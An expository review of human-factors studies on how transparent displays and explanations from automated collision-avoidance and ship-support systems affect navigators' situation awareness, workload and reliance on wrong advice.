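Ship navigators have taken part in several studies of automated collision avoidance. Most examined whether the navigators understood the system or liked its display, rather than whether they caught its mistakes. In one study, a survey from Antwerp, mariners were shown importance scores, which are similar to feature attributions.

### How a navigator avoids a collision

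A navigator on watch has to judge whether another ship will come too close, work out which ship must give way under the international collision regulations, and choose a change of course or speed. The usual measure of risk is the distance between the ships at their closest point of approach. Let r be the other ship's position relative to the navigator's own ship, and v its relative velocity. If neither ship changes course or speed, the closest approach comes after a time

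t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance at that moment is |r + vt|.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles north and 4 nautical miles east of it, is heading west at the same speed. The formula gives a distance of zero after 20 minutes, which means a collision. The table shows what would happen if the first ship acted now and the change took effect at once.

| Action | Closest distance | Result |
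|---|---|---|
| None | 0 miles | Collision |
| Turn 30° right | 1.5 miles | Passes behind the other ship |
| Turn 30° left | 1.5 miles | Passes in front of the other ship |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.8 miles | Passes behind the other ship |

The two turns leave the same distance, but the regulations favour the right turn. When two ships cross, the one that has the other on its right should give way and avoid passing in front. The other, called the stand-on ship, should keep its course and speed, so that each crew can predict what the other will do. Ships respond slowly, and turning away from one ship may bring a ship closer to another.

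If an automated system chooses the manoeuvre, the navigator has to supervise it by checking that the system has detected the other ship, applied the right rule and left enough room.

### What 34 navigators could see

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, two levels of traffic complexity and four levels of transparency.

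The design of the displays appears in van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. It adds information to a radar screen in three layers:

| Layer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the next change of course or speed, and whether the ship will give way |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of encounter, the directions open to the navigator's own ship, and the factors behind its choice of a safe speed |
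| Input | The identity and type of every detected ship, and the state of the sensors |

The decision comes first because a supervisor's most basic need is to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The other layers give the reasons for the decision, and then the data.

The researchers defined a situation's complexity by how much room the ship had to manoeuvre. In simple situations, the ship could turn either way, while in complex ones an obstacle such as a buoy or a third ship blocked some of its options.

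| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the system's plan | Longer when the display showed its reasoning | Longer |

Transparency also offset the effect of complexity on navigators' understanding of what the situation meant, which is one part of situation awareness. This may be because the analysis layer showed which directions were blocked, so navigators could see why the system had not chosen the obvious turn.

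A summary of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance. The journal article describes the effect on performance as a delay, though the summary's wording could suggest that navigators performed better. A delay of a few seconds would matter little 20 minutes before a collision but could matter a lot in the last two minutes. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical uses.

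The experiment measured whether navigators understood the system, not whether they would stop it from making a bad manoeuvre. Its traffic situations also left out bad weather and technical failures, and the ship was never in conflict with more than one other ship at a time. The results therefore provide little evidence about a case like the methanol tank's stuck flow sensor.

### Comparison with other safety-critical fields

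The experiment fills a gap in an earlier review by van de Merwe and colleagues, which covered 17 transparency experiments up to January 2021, none of them from shipping. Nine were military, and the rest came from fields such as aviation, driving and nuclear power. Few of the 17 used experienced people, and two of those that did used car drivers.

The results for navigators agree with the review on situation awareness and workload. Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and each found that transparency improved it or had no effect. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, people reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra text.

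The evidence on speed is less consistent. Of the experiments in which people responded to proposals from an automated system, two found that transparency sped up responses, one found that it slowed them, and one found no difference. The navigators' delay is therefore not unusual, and designers cannot assume that a more transparent display will lead to faster responses.

The review found the clearest benefits when people had to respond to proposals or could take over, but the results were unclear when people only monitored the automation. The navigators interpreted a system's plans, which is close to monitoring, so their better situation awareness is useful new evidence about monitoring tasks.

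In one experiment in the review, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked proposed diversions less often when the system was more transparent. The display may have already given them the information they needed, or it may have made them too willing to accept the proposals without checking.

### Passive decisions in a simulator

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tendency in nautical students and licensed navigators. Van de Merwe co-authored the paper, so this evidence does not come from an entirely separate group of researchers.

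The display layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of what the system was doing. The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But adding layers did not improve every part of situation awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions.

In an experiment by Zhang and Zhou that simulated a coastal trading vessel in the Baltic Sea, steering by autopilot and a high workload each reduced situation awareness, and the two effects added up. Both most strongly weakened people's ability to predict what would happen next. Navigators may prefer forecasts because automation weakens their own ability to make them.

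A forecast can also contribute to passivity if it covers only the system's plan. In the crossing example, a display that showed only "turn 30° right, pass at 1.5 miles" would give the navigator no reason to consider slowing down, even though that leaves more room. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, argue that navigators also need alternative decisions that are easy to carry out. A display could meet that need by showing two or three equally selectable manoeuvres, each with its closest passing distance.

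A navigator who leaves a good manoeuvre alone is doing the right thing, so passivity is not always harmful. Only a trial with wrong advice could show whether passivity is dangerous. An earlier study, *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, had navigators try suggested routes in a full simulator, but collected only their opinions on how trustworthy and interpretable the system was.

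### An aid that shows its confidence

*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) did include wrong advice, but its participants were 56 psychology students, not navigators. They did a simplified collision-avoidance task online, in which an aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or staying on course. Half the students also saw a figure for the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

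The 2022 paper calls the aid highly reliable. The fuller account that Pharmer and colleagues published in 2025 shows that only 24 of the aid's 32 recommended turns (75%) were correct. All eight recommendations to stay on course were correct, so 80% of its recommendations were correct overall.

| | Advice alone | Advice with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All advice followed | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Correct turns followed | 74.5% | 76.2% |
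| **Wrong turns followed** | **51.3%** | **60.6%** |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the confidence figures had no significant effect on how safely the ships passed or how much people trusted the aid. But the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points in the rate of wrong turns to a rise of about 26, so the experiment could have missed a harmful increase.

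The way the researchers set the confidence figures may explain why they had so little effect.

| Difficulty | Turns recommended | Wrong | Confidence shown | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0 | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 3 | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 5 | 65–69% | 64.3% |

The aid's accuracy ranged from 100% on easy turns to 58% on hard ones, but the confidence it displayed varied by only 15 points and never fell low enough to change the best choice. Someone choosing between left and right with no other information should follow the advice whether it is 65% or 80% likely to be right. The displayed confidence could only help someone who had made a separate judgement and needed to weigh it against the advice.

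The students followed the aid less on hard problems anyway, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers suggest that the students learned from the score after each trial that the aid was less reliable on hard problems.

The wrong advice was also not very dangerous. The researchers counted a turn as wrong if it scored worse on a combined measure of distance, efficiency and compliance with the regulations. Students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The experiment therefore tested whether people noticed a worse option, rather than whether they avoided a collision.

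The same paper reports a more encouraging result from another experiment, with 72 students, that people did better when they learned beforehand what information the aid used. The experiment compared these students with students in an earlier study, not with a randomly chosen group. The paper also gives two figures, 48% and 63%, for how often the earlier students followed advice to turn left. The new figure, 61%, is an increase only over the first. The paper says in one place that safety improved and in another that it did not. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explaining an aid in advance makes people safer.

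### Importance scores for speed and rudder

The study closest to a test of feature attributions is a survey by Jirak and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. They invited professional seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and half of those who reported their experience had spent more than six years at sea.

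Each respondent played the master of a ship whose officer had called for help too late. The survey went through these steps:

1. The respondent saw an electronic chart and the positions that nearby ships were broadcasting, and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do.
2. The same scene appeared again with a decision from a "maritime assistant" and importance scores for speed and rudder.
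3. After several such scenes, the respondent rated their trust in the assistant and the quality of its explanations.

The first set of scenes showed clear encounters. The second set was ambiguous, with four other ships, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. The researchers prepared the assistant's output in advance to match the correct decision, rather than using a working system.

Respondents found the output easy to understand. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average response to a statement that they had difficulty understanding it was 1.7. The median response to "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" was 2 (somewhat disagree). Their trust was moderate, with a median of 3 on the positive statements, and did not differ significantly between the clear and the ambiguous scenes.

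The survey does not rule out that the importance scores influenced decisions. The assistant was always right, and the respondents' own written decisions mostly matched the correct ones, so they had little to change whether the scores were useful or not. The survey also cannot show that the scores were harmless, because nobody saw them attached to a wrong decision.

There was also no control group that saw the assistant's decision without the scores. The ratings of the explanations are a rough guide at best, because the eight statements turned out to measure three different things. Respondents may also find a score easy to understand without being able to use it. The survey did not test whether they could, for example by asking them to predict from the scores what the assistant would do in a new situation.

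The survey does show that experienced mariners can look at such scores without finding them confusing. That is useful to know before a simulator trial, but it is a minimal requirement. In the crossing example, scores of 70 for rudder and 30 for speed would be easy to read, but they would not show the navigator which way to turn, which ship was the danger or how close it would pass.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, propose contrastive explanations, which are closer to the navigator's decision because they compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative. For the crossing example, one might read: "Turning right passes 1.5 miles behind the other ship. Turning left would pass in front of it." A navigator can check both statements on the radar. Pharmer and colleagues likewise suggest comparing the distances that different manoeuvres would leave between the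 ships.

### What the mariners worried about

The Antwerp respondents' written comments on the assistant's advantages and disadvantages are more informative than the ratings. Some pointed out that the assistant could be wrong "if sensors fail, or the input is faulty". They mentioned jamming (blocking satellite navigation signals) and spoofing (sending false ones). As with the stuck flow sensor, importance scores would not reveal such an error, but a navigator could find it by comparing the chart with the radar or looking out of the window.

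Others doubted that the assistant could handle a series of encounters, in which the manoeuvre that avoids one ship creates a problem with the next. Neither the survey's still images nor Pharmer's single-ship task could test this. Respondents also worried about distraction and yet more alarms on the bridge.

Many of the comments concerned skill. One respondent expected that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another wrote that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Yet respondents also listed giving young officers confidence as one of the assistant's advantages. Both can be true, which is dangerous because the officers who gain the most confidence from the assistant are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

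One respondent suggested a better use for the assistant, in which navigators could spend the time it saved on a deeper analysis of factors the assistant had no information about. This would make their review more independent of the system, but only if they spent the time that way.

### SHAP values for accidents, fuel and docking

Researchers have also applied feature attributions to maritime models that do not choose a manoeuvre, such as the models of accidents and ship detentions reviewed by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues. An inspector could use SHAP values from such a model to decide which ships to examine first.

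When such models are trained on accident reports, SHAP can attribute risk only to the factors that investigators recorded. If they recorded a ship's age but not its crew's fatigue, SHAP cannot attribute any risk to fatigue. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cite one analysis in which machinery damage was the dominant cause of accidents between 2014 and 2023, and other research in which human error was the main cause.

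Fuel use is a more promising application, because crews can change speed and trim and have hours to do so. The savings could also be large. According to Marijan and colleagues, fuel makes up about two thirds of a ship's cruising cost and more than a quarter of its total operating cost. They found that use of explainable methods for fuel consumption was still limited.

The value of an attribution depends on the data used to train the model. Many fuel models learn from noon reports, which crews fill in by hand once a day. Attributions from such a model may help explain why yesterday's consumption was high, but they cannot show the effect of a change made an hour ago. Onboard sensors record every few seconds, but shipowners usually keep those data private. Habits on board can also distort the records. If captains slow down in heavy seas, low speed will coincide with high resistance, and a model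 that lacks wave data will underestimate how much fuel a ship saves by slowing down.

An attribution for a ship-docking controller might show how much the distance to the quay, the ship's speed and the wind each contributed to a thrust command. An engineer could use this to check that the controller responds sensibly to wind. A forecast of the ship's speed when it touches the quay would be more useful to the person supervising the docking.

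The navigators in the simulator experiments and the respondents in Antwerp did not test any of these uses.

### Remote operation centres

Some ships will have their navigators on land. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and finds that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. It describes two supervisory roles. A backup operator follows the incoming information and decides when to take over, and so needs a display that shows developing problems. A passive-control operator stays on standby until the system requests intervention, and then needs a very short account of what has happened and how long there is to act.

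Operators may have less time to respond than any explanation takes to read. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues in which operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also made a material difference. Another study cited in the paper suggests that taking control of an automated inland vessel can take more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. A survey about merchant ships estimates that responding and regaining situation awareness takes minutes, partly because people may have to walk to the controls.

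Christensen and colleagues try to gain that time with a system called Semantic Lookout. When something unusual appears, such as a burning ship or a flag that warns of divers, the software draws several safe paths on the camera image. A model that interprets both images and text then picks one cautious path, or keeps the vessel where it is, and gives a brief reason. The operator can override the system at any moment with a joystick. Slowing the pump in the methanol tank is also meant to gain time.

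In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the system's choices matched people's judgements more closely than simple geometric rules did, and kept the vessel further from fires. Models that answered within ten seconds performed almost as well at scene understanding as slower ones. The researchers also tested the whole sequence on the water, from the alert to the operator taking over, and ran an early study of the interface.

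The trial on the water showed that the handover works, but it could not show how often an operator would notice that the system had picked a bad path, or whether the brief reason would help. Christensen and colleagues also knew of no published demonstration that one operator can acceptably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Many planned remote centres depend on this arrangement.
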